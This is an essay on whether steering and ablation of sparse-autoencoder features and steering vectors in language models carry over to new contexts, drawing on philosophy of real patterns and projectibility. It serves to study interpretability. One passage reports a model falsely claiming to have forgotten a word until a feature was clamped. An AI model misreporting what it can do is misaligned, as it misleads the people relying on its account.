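# Whether interventions on interpretability features generalize beyond the contexts in which the features were found

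## Features, interventions and what it means for an effect to generalize

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside artificial neural networks such as large language models. In a common type of experiment, researchers first find a feature, a pattern in the model's internal numbers that is associated with some concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or refusing a request. They then strengthen or remove that pattern while the model runs and observe the effect on the output. If strengthening a "bridge" feature makes the model write about bridges, the feature seems to do roughly what its label suggests.

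Researchers usually find a feature on one set of texts and want to use it on others. It is an open question whether intervening on the feature still has the same effect there. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that an intervention may work in one setting and fail to transfer to another. This matters for safety because anyone who hopes to suppress deception by editing a feature needs the edit to work on untested inputs. It also bears on whether the feature is a real pattern, which depends on what philosophers call projectibility, a pattern's capacity to support predictions about unseen cases.

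### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its own contribution to the vector it receives:

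new activation = old activation + attention output + feed-forward output

In each layer, the attention part mostly brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms what is already there. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. Later layers read from it, so a researcher can alter it at one layer and let the rest of the model compute from the altered version.

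An activation with a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A feature is a direction in that space that researchers take to represent a concept or a function, and the further an activation lies along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present. The idea that networks represent concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the current popularity of the hypothesis to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, and notes that the word "feature" in the hypothesis is hard to define.

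Definitions of "feature" differ in a way that matters for generalization. Barez and colleagues count a structure as a feature of a concept only if its activation both predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call any subspace (a direction, or the span of several) a feature and leave its meaning to be determined by further evidence. Under the stricter definition, a direction whose effects disappear on new prompts was perhaps never a feature of that concept. The looser definition is more convenient for asking whether effects generalize, because it leaves that question open.

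Barez and colleagues point out that a direction which makes a model refuse requests, or stops it refusing, is not necessarily the only place where the model represents refusal. On new prompts, the model may rely on another structure that the edit does not change.

### Two ways of finding a feature

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition: networks pack more concepts than they have dimensions into overlapping directions. To undo the packing, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation x into one number per dictionary entry, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from those numbers:

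fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = b₀ + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so an entry is either off or active to some positive degree. The weights wᵢ and bᵢ determine when entry i is active. The decoder direction dᵢ is what the entry contributes to the activation, and it is the thing a researcher later adds or removes. Training pulls in two directions at once, towards an accurate reconstruction and towards little activity:

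loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (total activity of the entries)

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a given token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give each entry a learned threshold and penalize the number of active entries instead of their total activity. Their dictionaries for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model have about 16,000 and 65,000 entries.

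This training uses no labels. Researchers add them afterwards, typically by reading the texts on which an entry is most active or by having another language model read them. The label therefore describes what the encoder vector wᵢ detects, while the intervention uses the decoder direction dᵢ, and the two are generally different. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, take dᵢ as the feature because they treat the encoder as a detector and the decoder as the part that generates.

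The other common method begins with a concept the researcher already has in mind. One collects examples that show a behaviour and examples that don't, and subtracts the averages. The result is a steering vector:

v = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, do this with multiple-choice questions. Each question has two options, A and B, one of which expresses the trait under study, such as sycophancy. They record the activation at the answer letter for each option, take the difference, and average the differences over the dataset. They also randomize which letter goes with the trait, because otherwise the vector might encode little more than "A" versus "B". When there are no matched pairs, a common substitute is to take the average activation over the examples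 with the behaviour and subtract the average over the whole dataset, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes.

### Three interventions

The simplest intervention adds the direction to the activation:

x′ = x + s·d

Here d is a steering vector or an SAE decoder direction, and s is the strength. A negative s steers in the opposite direction. The edit is the same for every prompt.

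Clamping fixes the value of an SAE feature at a chosen number c. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the reconstruction x̂ and the error x − x̂, change the one feature value inside the reconstruction, and put the error back untouched. The last step is important. The reconstruction misses up to 35% of the variance, so swapping it in for the real activation would disturb the model even with no feature changed. With the error restored, everything else cancels and the formula shrinks to

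x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x))dᵢ

Clamping is addition with a strength that depends on the prompt. If c is 5, the clamp adds five units of dᵢ where the feature is off and subtracts three where the feature is already at 8. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses plain addition to avoid this change of sign. Clamping above the feature's natural maximum also avoids it, and Templeton and colleagues typically had to go outside the natural range to get interesting results. They set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its observed maximum, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

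Steering vectors have no encoder, but they have a counterpart to clamping. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) writes it as x′ = x − (u·x)u + s·v, where u is the vector v scaled to length one. The middle term removes the activation's existing component along v, and the last term adds a fixed amount of v. When s is zero, the operation only removes the existing component.

Ablation removes an SAE feature's contribution. Zero ablation sets the value to zero, and mean ablation sets it to an average f̄ᵢ over some reference texts:

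x′ = x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ (zero ablation)

x′ = x + (f̄ᵢ − fᵢ(x))dᵢ (mean ablation)

Both are clamps with a particular choice of c. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define these and several other variants for whole components of a model, and the choice among them matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes that zero is an arbitrary value for such a component and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Zero is more plausibly neutral for an SAE feature, since most features are off on most tokens. The problem with mean ablation is that the average comes from particular texts. If a researcher uses that average on texts where the feature is normally less active, the intervention meant to remove the feature will instead increase its activation.

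An intervention also includes the location of the edit. Templeton and colleagues clamp the feature at every token position, whereas Tan and colleagues add their vector only at the last token. The claim that "steering with this feature works" leaves the layer, position, strength and type of edit unspecified.

### The effect of an intervention in a context

To compare effects one needs a number. Pick an output measure m, for example the score a model gives to answer A minus the score it gives to answer B. Let a context C be a set of prompts of some kind. The effect of an intervention I in that context is the average change in the measure:

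E(I, C) = average over prompts p in C of [m(p with I) − m(p without I)]

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines the effect in the same way and uses narrow contexts, in which the task, the answer and the prompt length are fixed. According to Joshi and colleagues, intervention experiments can support claims about an average over prompts.

An intervention's average effect can look like a success even when the measure moves the wrong way on many inputs. If an intervention meant to raise the measure raises it by 0.6 on 70 of 100 prompts and lowers it by 0.4 on the other 30, the average effect is (70 × 0.6 − 30 × 0.4) / 100 = +0.30. Tan and colleagues call inputs like those 30 "anti-steerable", and real datasets contain them.

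Suppose the intervention and its effect on each type of prompt stay the same, and only the mixture of prompts changes. In a new context with 30 prompts of the first type and 70 of the second, the average effect is (30 × 0.6 − 70 × 0.4) / 100 = −0.10. The average has changed sign, although the model handles each prompt as it did before. A reader could have anticipated this possibility from the spread of effects across prompts in the discovery context, but not from the +0.30 average alone.

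Duan measures this spread using the cosine of the angle between the change on each prompt and the average change (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions). Each change covers the scores of all possible next tokens together. The example has only a single number per prompt, so the cosine is just a sign, and the average over the first 100 prompts is (70 − 30) / 100 = 0.40. Duan also has a version that ignores the sign and measures only whether the changes lie along one axis. That version gives the example a perfect 1, so it would miss the problem completely.

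Testing generalization then means comparing E(I, C) in the discovery context with E(I, C) in a new one. The two values need not be equal, since a refusal feature can barely raise the refusal rate of a model that already refuses 99% of requests. An intervention generalizes if its effect in the new context is the one that would have been predicted from the discovery context. This can be called counterfactual generalization, although "counterfactual" has a different meaning in Judea Pearl's causal ladder, where it concerns what would have happened on the same input.

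Tan and colleagues divide the effect of the carried-over vector in the new context by the effect of a vector made in that context. A low ratio means that the vector failed to carry over. If the effect is low but the ratio is near one, the behaviour is hard to steer in that context by this method.

### Which contexts are new, and how new

The discovery context covers everything used to find, label or tune the feature and its intervention, which can include several sets of text. Templeton and colleagues drew their example texts from general web and research datasets that contained none of the human-assistant dialogues used to fine-tune Claude. They labelled the feature using only texts where it was active, but ran their steering experiments on prompts in that dialogue format and on prompts where the feature was inactive. In this respect, even the early demonstrations went beyond the contexts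 that produced the labels. He and colleagues looked for refusal features using an example in which a user asks how to hack into a computer system and the assistant declines. They then tested whether those features produce refusals on both harmless and harmful requests across three datasets.

New contexts can lie at very different distances from the old one:

| Distance | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
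| New prompts of the same kind | The particular questions | Held-out items from the same multiple-choice dataset |
| Changed system prompt or template | The instructions or format around the question | A system prompt that asks for the opposite behaviour |
| New task | What the model has to produce | Free-form answers instead of a choice between A and B |
| New setting | The whole situation of use | An agent that calls tools over many steps |

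For the second row, Tan and colleagues insert text that encourages or discourages the behaviour, either as the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) or at the start of the user's message, and apply a vector from one version to another. For the third row, *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) cites earlier work that found limited transfer from multiple-choice training to open-ended generation. The last row differs most from the conditions in most experiments, because an agent's context fills with tool outputs, code and its own earlier steps, and a clamp at every token acts on all of them.

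The rows are ranked by how much of the discovery context they preserve. Effects do not necessarily weaken steadily from row to row, and a small change of template could weaken an effect more than a change of task.

### How an effect can fail to carry over

Suppose an intervention has an average effect of +0.30 in the context where researchers found the feature, but an average effect of zero in a new context. The intervention may have no effect on any prompt in the new context. This is trivially true of zero ablation when the feature is never active there, because the edit −fᵢ(x)dᵢ is then zero, and the result doesn't show what the feature would do if it were active. But the average can also be zero because the effect is +0.6 on 40 prompts and −0.4 on the other 60. Reporting "no effect" would then be badly misleading, because the intervention affects every prompt.

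A shift in the mixture of prompts alone can also reverse an effect, as with the −0.10 above. So can clamping a feature to a value that is above its usual level in one context and below it in another. For most purposes, a reversed effect is worse than one that vanishes, because a user who trusts the intervention gets more of the behaviour it was supposed to reduce.

In other cases the direction still works but the strength is wrong. The useful range differs between features even within one model. Templeton and colleagues typically tried values between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum, and found that extreme values, around 100 times, usually reduced the output to nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Jørgensen and Hansen choose a separate strength for each feature, from candidates between 100 and 575 in the units of their SAE. If the right strength also differs between contexts,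 an intervention with a fixed strength will appear ineffective in some contexts where a higher strength would have worked. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the user can retune the strength. Any prompts used to retune it become part of the discovery context, so the researcher needs fresh ones to check the result.

Finally, an intervention may move the target measure as predicted but also change other things. E(I, C) does not capture these side effects because it records only one measure. Duan tracks them by counting how many features at a later layer shift by more than a set threshold, relative to the size of the change in the output. If a refusal feature still produces refusals in a new setting but now also garbles the answers to ordinary questions, its effect has generalized on the measure its finders chose, but the feature is of little use in deployment.

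## Projectibility as a test of whether a pattern is real

Philosophers have worked out several tests for which patterns will hold in new cases. Nelson Goodman devised his with emeralds in mind, Daniel Dennett with simple computer simulations, and James Woodward with ordinary causes. None of these tests was about SAE features or steering, so applying them to features is an inference. The philosophers who come closest to applying them this way took part in a 2026 exchange about language models and linguistics.

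### Goodman's riddle

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman discussed an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone observes it before some future time t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colors for emeralds first observed after t. Nearly everyone would predict green. Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible, meaning that observed cases support predictions about unobserved ones, and asked what makes them so.

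The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but this doesn't rule it out, because whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words a person starts with. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if observed before t, otherwise green) would define "green" as "grue if observed before t, otherwise bleen", so to them "green" would be the word that mentions a time. Goodman's answer was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have a long record of using it to make predictions, which "grue" lacks.

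Someone who labels an SAE feature faces the same problem. Suppose that the 50 texts on which a feature is most active all show an assistant declining a harmful request. The label "refusal" fits all 50, but so does "an apology at the start of an English reply" if the assistant apologizes that way each time. The second label is much less artificial than "grue", since a network could easily represent the pattern it describes. Entrenchment doesn't help much either, because the past successful uses of "refusal" were in describing people, not activations. Another 50 texts of the same kind would not show which label is right. The researcher needs texts that only one of the labels fits, such as a refusal without an apology or a refusal in French.

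### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett's article "Real Patterns" (1991) bases its account of patterns on compression. A pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than the "bit map", which lists everything bit by bit. The description need only exist, "whether or not anyone can concoct it" (quoted in McAllister 2026, *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*). *Real patterns and indispensability*, by Suñé and Martínez, illustrates the idea with two strings of a million digits. One records the tosses of a fair coin, and no way of conveying it is substantially shorter than writing out the digits. The other is "01" repeated half a million times, and that phrase describes it completely.

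Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Certain small shapes, called gliders, travel across the grid. Ladyman points out in *Patterns All The Way Up* that two appearances of the same glider a few steps apart have no cells in common, so only its structure persists. Still, anyone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be after a thousand steps without computing every cell, provided nothing gets in its way.

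We can apply the same standard to a feature label. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of 10,000 texts. Listing those texts takes about 4,700 bits. If the label "about bridges" is wrong for only 100 of the 10,000, someone who has the texts and can recognize which are about bridges can reconstruct the list from the label and its exceptions, which take about 800 bits. The label therefore captures a real pattern by Dennett's first criterion. But the label "about bridges in texts collected before today, about rivers in later ones" shortens the existing list by almost exactly as much, so compressing data already collected does not solve Goodman's riddle.

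Dennett's second criterion, which McAllister describes as projectability, is that one can use the pattern to predict future cases better than chance. This allows several real patterns in the same data, each with a different amount of noise, so a crude label and a refined one could both qualify.

McAllister also objects to the compression criterion itself, because how well a pattern compresses a dataset depends on everything else in the dataset. If one cause stays fixed while the others change, a spurious pattern may give the shorter description even though the first cause is still at work. If so, a label could be the best summary of a feature's activity on encyclopedia articles and a poor one on computer code, even if the feature does the same thing in both.

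### Rainforest realism

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross turned Dennett's idea into a general account of what exists. The name of their view, rainforest realism, contrasts with the "desert landscape" of W. V. Quine, whose ideal scientific theory would mention only physical objects and sets of them. Ladyman and Ross also admit gases, species, chemical bonds and any other real pattern. They count a pattern as real if it is projectible, it compresses something, and no simpler real pattern makes it redundant.

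In Suñé and Martínez's account of the first condition, x projects y if one can calculate y from x, as an astronomer calculates a planet's future position from the present positions of several bodies. A pattern is projectible if it makes such calculations possible for many inputs that nobody has observed. Requiring unobserved inputs is meant to exclude a device that only stores an answer. Suñé and Martínez doubt that this is enough, because a long list of inputs and outputs is formally the same as one big input and one big output, which a device could also store. They therefore also require the calculating device to be very simple. For features, the analogue of the stored list is a table of every prompt a team has tried and the effect of steering on each, which may be perfectly accurate but of no use for predicting the effect on a new prompt.

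The compression condition is Dennett's with a different measure, logical depth, which is the number of steps it takes to produce a string from the shortest program for it. The pattern must have a model that carries information about some other pattern in an encoding with less logical depth than the bit map. Suñé and Martínez replace logical depth with the more usual Kolmogorov complexity K(D), the length of the shortest program that outputs D. K(D|P) is the length of the shortest such program when P is available as an input.

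The last condition says that no physically possible device could project the same data from another real pattern of lower logical depth. It is meant to keep redundant patterns out, but Suñé and Martínez found a way around their version of it. Take three random strings A₁, A₂ and A₃ of 200 megabytes each, join them, and let the dataset D be two copies of the result. Nothing much shorter than 600 megabytes can reproduce D. Now let Q be A₁ followed by 200 megabytes of irrelevant noise. Q carries information about D, and no pattern shorter than Q reproduces all of D, so Q counts as real, noise included. Their repair is to call Q dispensable if there is a simpler pattern P for which

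K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P)

Once P is available, in other words, Q does not help at all.

This repaired condition is a useful check on feature labels. If every effect of steering with a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature follows from the simpler claim that the direction raises the probability of the word "bridge", the richer label is unnecessary. It would be justified if it also predicted other effects, such as the model starting to mention San Francisco or describing the bridge in a language that has another word for it.

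### Predicting activity and predicting effects

A feature's label can be used to predict two things: whether the feature will be active on a new text (the value of fᵢ(x)), and how changing the feature will affect what the model does in a new context (the effect E(I, C)). Predictions of the first kind can be right every time even if predictions of the second kind are wrong.

A relation can be highly projectible in Goodman's sense and still fail under intervention. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward defines an intervention on X as a change to X that can affect Y only through X. A relation between X and Y is invariant if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on X. The relation between barometer readings and storms is the standard example of one that is not invariant. Falling readings predict storms in new towns and new years, but pushing the needle down by hand does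 not bring on a storm, because air pressure drives both the reading and the weather.

Something similar can happen inside a model. Suppose that two directions, a and b, each have the value 1 when a user asks for something harmful and 0 otherwise. The later layers compute a refusal score

m = 2b

and make no use of a. Then m = 2a is true of every text, and "harmful request" is a perfect label for both directions. Now take a harmless request and add 1 to each direction in turn. Adding it to b raises the refusal score by 2, while adding it to a does nothing. No quantity of further text would have revealed this difference, since a and b agree on all of it.

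Suppose next that the later layers compute

m = 2bc

where c is 1 in a conversation and 0 in source code. Adding 1 to b now raises the score by 2 in conversations and by nothing in code. So an experiment on conversations would correctly show that b causes refusals there, and would give no reason to expect the same in code. Someone who shares Ian Hacking's view that things are real if people can use them to manipulate other things might be satisfied with b as it stands. A company that wants to use b in a coding assistant could not be.

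Adding a direction d to the activation may also not count as an intervention on a single feature, because directions overlap in superposition. If later layers read a second concept along a vector r, adding s·d changes that reading by s(r·d). With an overlap r·d of 0.05 and a strength s of 100, the reading changes by 5 units, which may be more than it ever changes in ordinary text. Any change in the output could then come from the second concept, so Woodward's condition fails. The outcome may also vary between contexts, since the second concept may matter in some and not in others.

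Conversely, a direction might reliably produce refusals even though its encoder is active on such varied texts that nobody can find a good label for it. Good prediction of activity is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for good prediction of effects. Ladyman uses "projectible" in a sense that covers both, since successful scientific representations support counterfactual inference as well as prediction. For example, Newton's law of gravitation implies that the Earth's orbit would be less stable without the Moon. If we apply that standard to claims about how a model works, a label that has only passed tests on new text does not yet meet it.

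### How far a real pattern must reach

A real feature need not have the same effect everywhere, since very little in science does. Ladyman gives many examples of patterns that he counts as real relative to a domain and a scale. Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, is only approximate, and it holds only if the volume changes slowly. A pendulum swings harmonically only for a while. The elements of chemistry do not exist at temperatures where nuclei cannot hold on to electrons. Woodward's invariance also has degrees. For example, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, but only up to a limit. Templeton and colleagues found a similar limit when they clamped features at extreme values.

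By this reasoning, a refusal feature that works only in English conversations may still be a real feature of English conversations. Its failure in French or in code is evidence only against the claim that it applies more widely.

This tolerance creates a loophole, because one can rescue any claim by narrowing its scope to the cases where it worked. "Grue" is built the same way, with one rule for the cases already seen and another for the rest. *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* (2026) helps by not counting a regularity as invariant if it holds only under transformations that its description was tailored to admit. For a feature, this means stating the scope first and then testing it on prompts that were not used to set it. It also helps to have an explanation for the limit. Ray optics fails when the wavelength of light is no longer small compared with the objects in its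 path, and wave optics explains why. A researcher who knew that later layers multiply b by c could likewise predict where steering with b will fail.

McAllister doubts that projectibility shows whether a pattern is real. Any dataset is the sum of any pattern one likes and a remainder, which one may call noise. Saying that a pattern projects from dataset A to dataset B therefore means only that the noise in B is no greater than in A. This helps keep track of a claim's scope, but in McAllister's view it doesn't show which patterns correspond to structures in the world. If a final dataset contained every observation that science will ever make, the order in which people collected them would be irrelevant to what exists. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

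Accepting this conclusion makes little practical difference. Someone about to deploy a steered model has no final dataset and needs to know how the model will behave on prompts that nobody has run. Only the scope of the claim matters for that purpose, whether or not the pattern is called real.

Ladyman also asks for independent lines of evidence. Physicists accepted atoms when quite different methods of counting them gave matching numbers. Similar evidence for a feature would be that an SAE feature and a steering vector, found by different methods on different texts, have the same effects in a context neither came from. A feature found by only one SAE, trained on one collection of texts, is more likely to be a by-product of that SAE.

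### The exchange on language models and grammar

An exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* applies these ideas directly to language models. The main article, *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), argues that the models learn real grammatical structure. It treats notions such as "subject" and "agreement" as real patterns in Dennett's sense, useful for describing both people and models even if neither has them built in.

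In a commentary, *The language of real patterns*, Ladyman and the philosopher Ryan Nefdt commend the idea but ask whether the patterns are in linguistic output or in cognition. Language models are trained to predict the next token, and Ladyman and Nefdt think it remains to be seen whether the patterns a model learns are the ones in speakers' heads. They also suggest that Futrell and Mahowald may have reversed Dennett's example. In the Game of Life, complex shapes emerge from simple discrete rules. If language is like that, formal grammar might be the underlying rule, not the emergent pattern.

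Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that beliefs are a better comparison than gliders. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese without having thought about it, so there is probably no item in the head that consistently corresponds to a belief. We can still predict people's behaviour by attributing beliefs to them. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that a pattern can be real, and can explain things, without matching any single mechanism.

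The exchange is about grammar, but both points extend to features. Nefdt and Ladyman's question, whether a pattern is in the texts or in the model's processing, applies to any feature label. A pattern in the texts may be enough to predict a feature's activity on new text, but predicting the effect of an intervention requires a pattern in the processing. If Futrell and Mahowald are right about beliefs, "refusal" could be a real pattern in a model's behaviour even if no single direction represents it. A failed edit to one direction would then not be evidence against describing the model in terms of refusal. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) similarly hold that language models can capture what is and is not possible in a language without revealing all of its causes or mechanisms.

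Another commentator, the philosopher Raphaël Millière, comes closest to a test for features. Millière thinks "real pattern" is too permissive a category, since it includes many stable statistical regularities, and wants to know which algorithm a model implements. To test a hypothesis about this, a researcher might run the model on "The key to the cabinet" and on "The keys to the cabinet", then copy the subspace of activations thought to encode the subject's number from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now continue with "are" instead of "is", and the same swap should work across many sentences. However, a sufficiently contrived mapping can make any network appear to implement any algorithm. Millière therefore asks for simple mappings, and for correct predictions under novel interventions and on inputs unlike the training data.

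That demand is very close to counterfactual generalization, and the source itself makes it. However, it concerns swapping activations between two runs, which normally inserts values that the model produced on a real input. Steering at several times a feature's maximum activation inserts values that the model did not produce that way, so a subspace that passes Millière's test could still behave unpredictably under steering. Futrell and Mahowald welcome the programme but expect it to give less tidy answers, partly because an overly flexible interpretability method can find structure that is not there.

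## The view that features are working parts whose effects carry over

The most optimistic view of features is that they are working parts of a model. On this view, the model learns reusable concepts in training, and later layers use each concept in the same way whatever the prompt. Editing a feature should then have much the same effect on new prompts as on those where it was found, or at least an effect predictable from its label. The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's 2024 experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet. Supporters can also cite two older arguments for believing in electrons and a 2025 study of how models behave on unfamiliar inputs.

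### The bridge and other demonstrations

Templeton and colleagues first checked what the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to. They had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the label fitted the text at about 1,000 places where the feature was active, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clear match). Where the feature was strongly active, the text nearly always referred to the bridge. It was also weakly active on text about other bridges and San Francisco landmarks.

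They then tested the feature on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. In every language, it had the highest average activity of any feature in the dictionary. It was also active on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

The effects of steering ranged just as widely. The model claimed to be the bridge when asked about its physical form, which it normally says it lacks. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) describes a steered version that the public could try for 24 hours in May 2024. Asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison reports in a blog post, also titled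 *Golden Gate Claude*, that when he asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

A second feature, from the smallest of the three SAEs, activates on transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to five times its maximum activation, the model mentioned a bridge in an answer that otherwise would not have included one. This result is weaker than the first because such a broad label would have fitted many other answers too.

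The demonstrations on computer code are less famous but allow more exact predictions. One feature is active on bugs, such as the variable name "right" misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, C or Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English directions. When Templeton and colleagues clamped this feature to three times its maximum, the model printed an error message for code that had no error. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum, the model processed code with a real bug and printed the result that the corrected code would have given. Another feature is active on functions that add numbers. They clamped it to five times its maximum while the model processed a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model output 3, with an explanation that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

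### Why steering counted as confirmation

A feature could respond reliably to a concept without affecting the model's behaviour, just as a barometer needle tracks the weather without affecting it. Templeton and colleagues used steering to rule this out. They steered on prompts where the feature was inactive, so they were testing its label against behaviour that hadn't been used to choose it. Their predictions were correct, which they took as compelling evidence that their interpretations match how the model uses the features. Anthropic's announcement of the results also concludes that features shape behaviour and are not merely correlated with concepts in the input.

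A rough calculation shows why a few successes could seem so convincing. Suppose clamping the feature has a 1 in 2 chance of making the model add when it should multiply if the "addition" label is right, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if the feature has nothing to do with addition. Seeing the model add then multiplies the odds in favour of the label by 500. But the result doesn't distinguish "addition" from a rival label such as "give the sum of any two numbers nearby", which predicts the same answer. The calculation also assumes that nobody searched through many features and prompts for a success, which is why a later replication on Llama, a family of open models, matters.

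Removing a feature keeps the model closer to its normal operation than clamping the feature at ten times its maximum, so it provides a different kind of evidence. Templeton and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

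They then changed the sentence to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, but removing the California or Los Angeles feature now made little difference. One would expect this change from the features' labels, since a team's state has little to do with its rivals.

Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the features with the largest effects mostly described the input or the output, with no interesting intermediate steps. Even on the Sacramento prompt, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal had the largest effects. The labels helped explain the effects afterwards, but activity alone would have been a poor guide to which features to remove.

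Templeton and colleagues hope that interpretability could show whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in use, and they note that this requires the analysis to hold on unfamiliar inputs. They found it encouraging that the features work on images. They were also encouraged that many features respond both to a concept in the abstract and to concrete instances of it, so an SAE trained on discussions of a danger might also detect the danger itself. For example, one feature is active both on discussions of security vulnerabilities and on vulnerable code.

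Both observations are about when features are active, and neither shows that an intervention has its predicted effect in a new setting. The vulnerability feature provides some evidence of this, because clamping it made the model write a program with a buffer overflow, a classic security bug. Generalization was also limited, since some features for basic elements of Python code were active on Java but not on more distant languages such as Haskell.

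### Hacking's argument from manipulation

The philosopher Ian Hacking gave a general reason for treating success of this kind as evidence that something exists. *Representing and Intervening* (1983) takes up an old dispute about whether electrons are real or only a useful fiction for predicting what instruments will show. Hacking was impressed by an experiment in which physicists searching for quarks changed the electric charge on a tiny ball of niobium by spraying it with positrons or electrons. He concluded that if people can spray electrons, then electrons are real.

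The argument depends on using electrons as tools. Physicists who merely study a supposed entity may be misreading their instruments. But once they understand its causal powers well enough to build devices that rely on them, and those devices regularly work when used to investigate something else, it becomes very hard to doubt that the entity exists. The argument does not require any particular theory of electrons to be true, since physicists have held several and the spray would have worked under any of them.

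Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, liken features to subatomic particles, unseen entities that researchers have to posit and then discover. By Hacking's standard, though, most steering demonstrations are experiments on features rather than experiments that use features to study something else. Researchers clamped the bridge feature, for example, to learn about that feature.

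One of Templeton and colleagues' cases comes closer to tool use. They asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, which is impossible for a transformer that still has the word in its context. Clamping a feature for internal conflict to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. Here the researchers used a feature to get information about something other than the feature itself. However, this was a single prompt, and Hacking's argument requires tools that work regularly.

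Even a feature that worked regularly could have the wrong label. On Hacking's account, we can be sure that electrons exist and still be wrong about their nature, and a feature's label is a small theory about its nature. The bridge demonstrations rule out the simplest rival interpretation, that the direction only raises the probability of the word "bridge", because that would not explain a story about a car on a foggy day. They show less clearly what the feature normally does. The feature is active on the many texts people write about the bridge, but there it doesn't lead the model to claim to be a bridge, and the label "references to the Golden Gate Bridge" gives no reason to expect that claim.

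Templeton and colleagues suspect that steering needs values beyond a feature's natural range because related features are normally active together, whereas steering changes only one. If so, a label can correctly describe a feature's ordinary role and still be a poor guide to what happens at ten times its natural maximum. They acknowledge that they could be misled if a feature's activity didn't match its effects, but they had seen no evidence of such a mismatch in 2024. Anthropic's later study of steering against social bias, however, found effects that the labels would not have predicted.

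Agreement between methods would also support this view, as it supported the existence of atoms. For each of seven features that had steered the model successfully, Templeton and colleagues built a steering vector from the one or two examples used to find the feature. Two of the vectors worked about as well as the features, and the other five did not usefully steer the model. This result only weakly supports the idea that different methods find the same parts, but it is not strong evidence against it either, because one or two examples are very little to build a vector from.

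### The no-miracles argument

Hilary Putnam's 1970s defence of scientific realism starts from successful prediction rather than manipulation. Theories about atoms and genes keep making correct predictions, often about things nobody had looked at before. This success would be a miracle if atoms and genes did not exist or were nothing like what the theories describe. The better explanation is that the theories are at least roughly true.

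Ayonrinde and Jaburi supply the first half of this argument for neural networks. The world contains regularities, a model's training data reflects them, and the model generalizes to the extent that it has learned them. Its correct answers on unseen inputs therefore come from internal structure rather than luck, and researchers can hope to extract that structure. An explanation of the model needs more than the same outputs to be "explanatorily faithful"; its intermediate steps must also closely match the model's activations, layer by layer, on some distribution of inputs.

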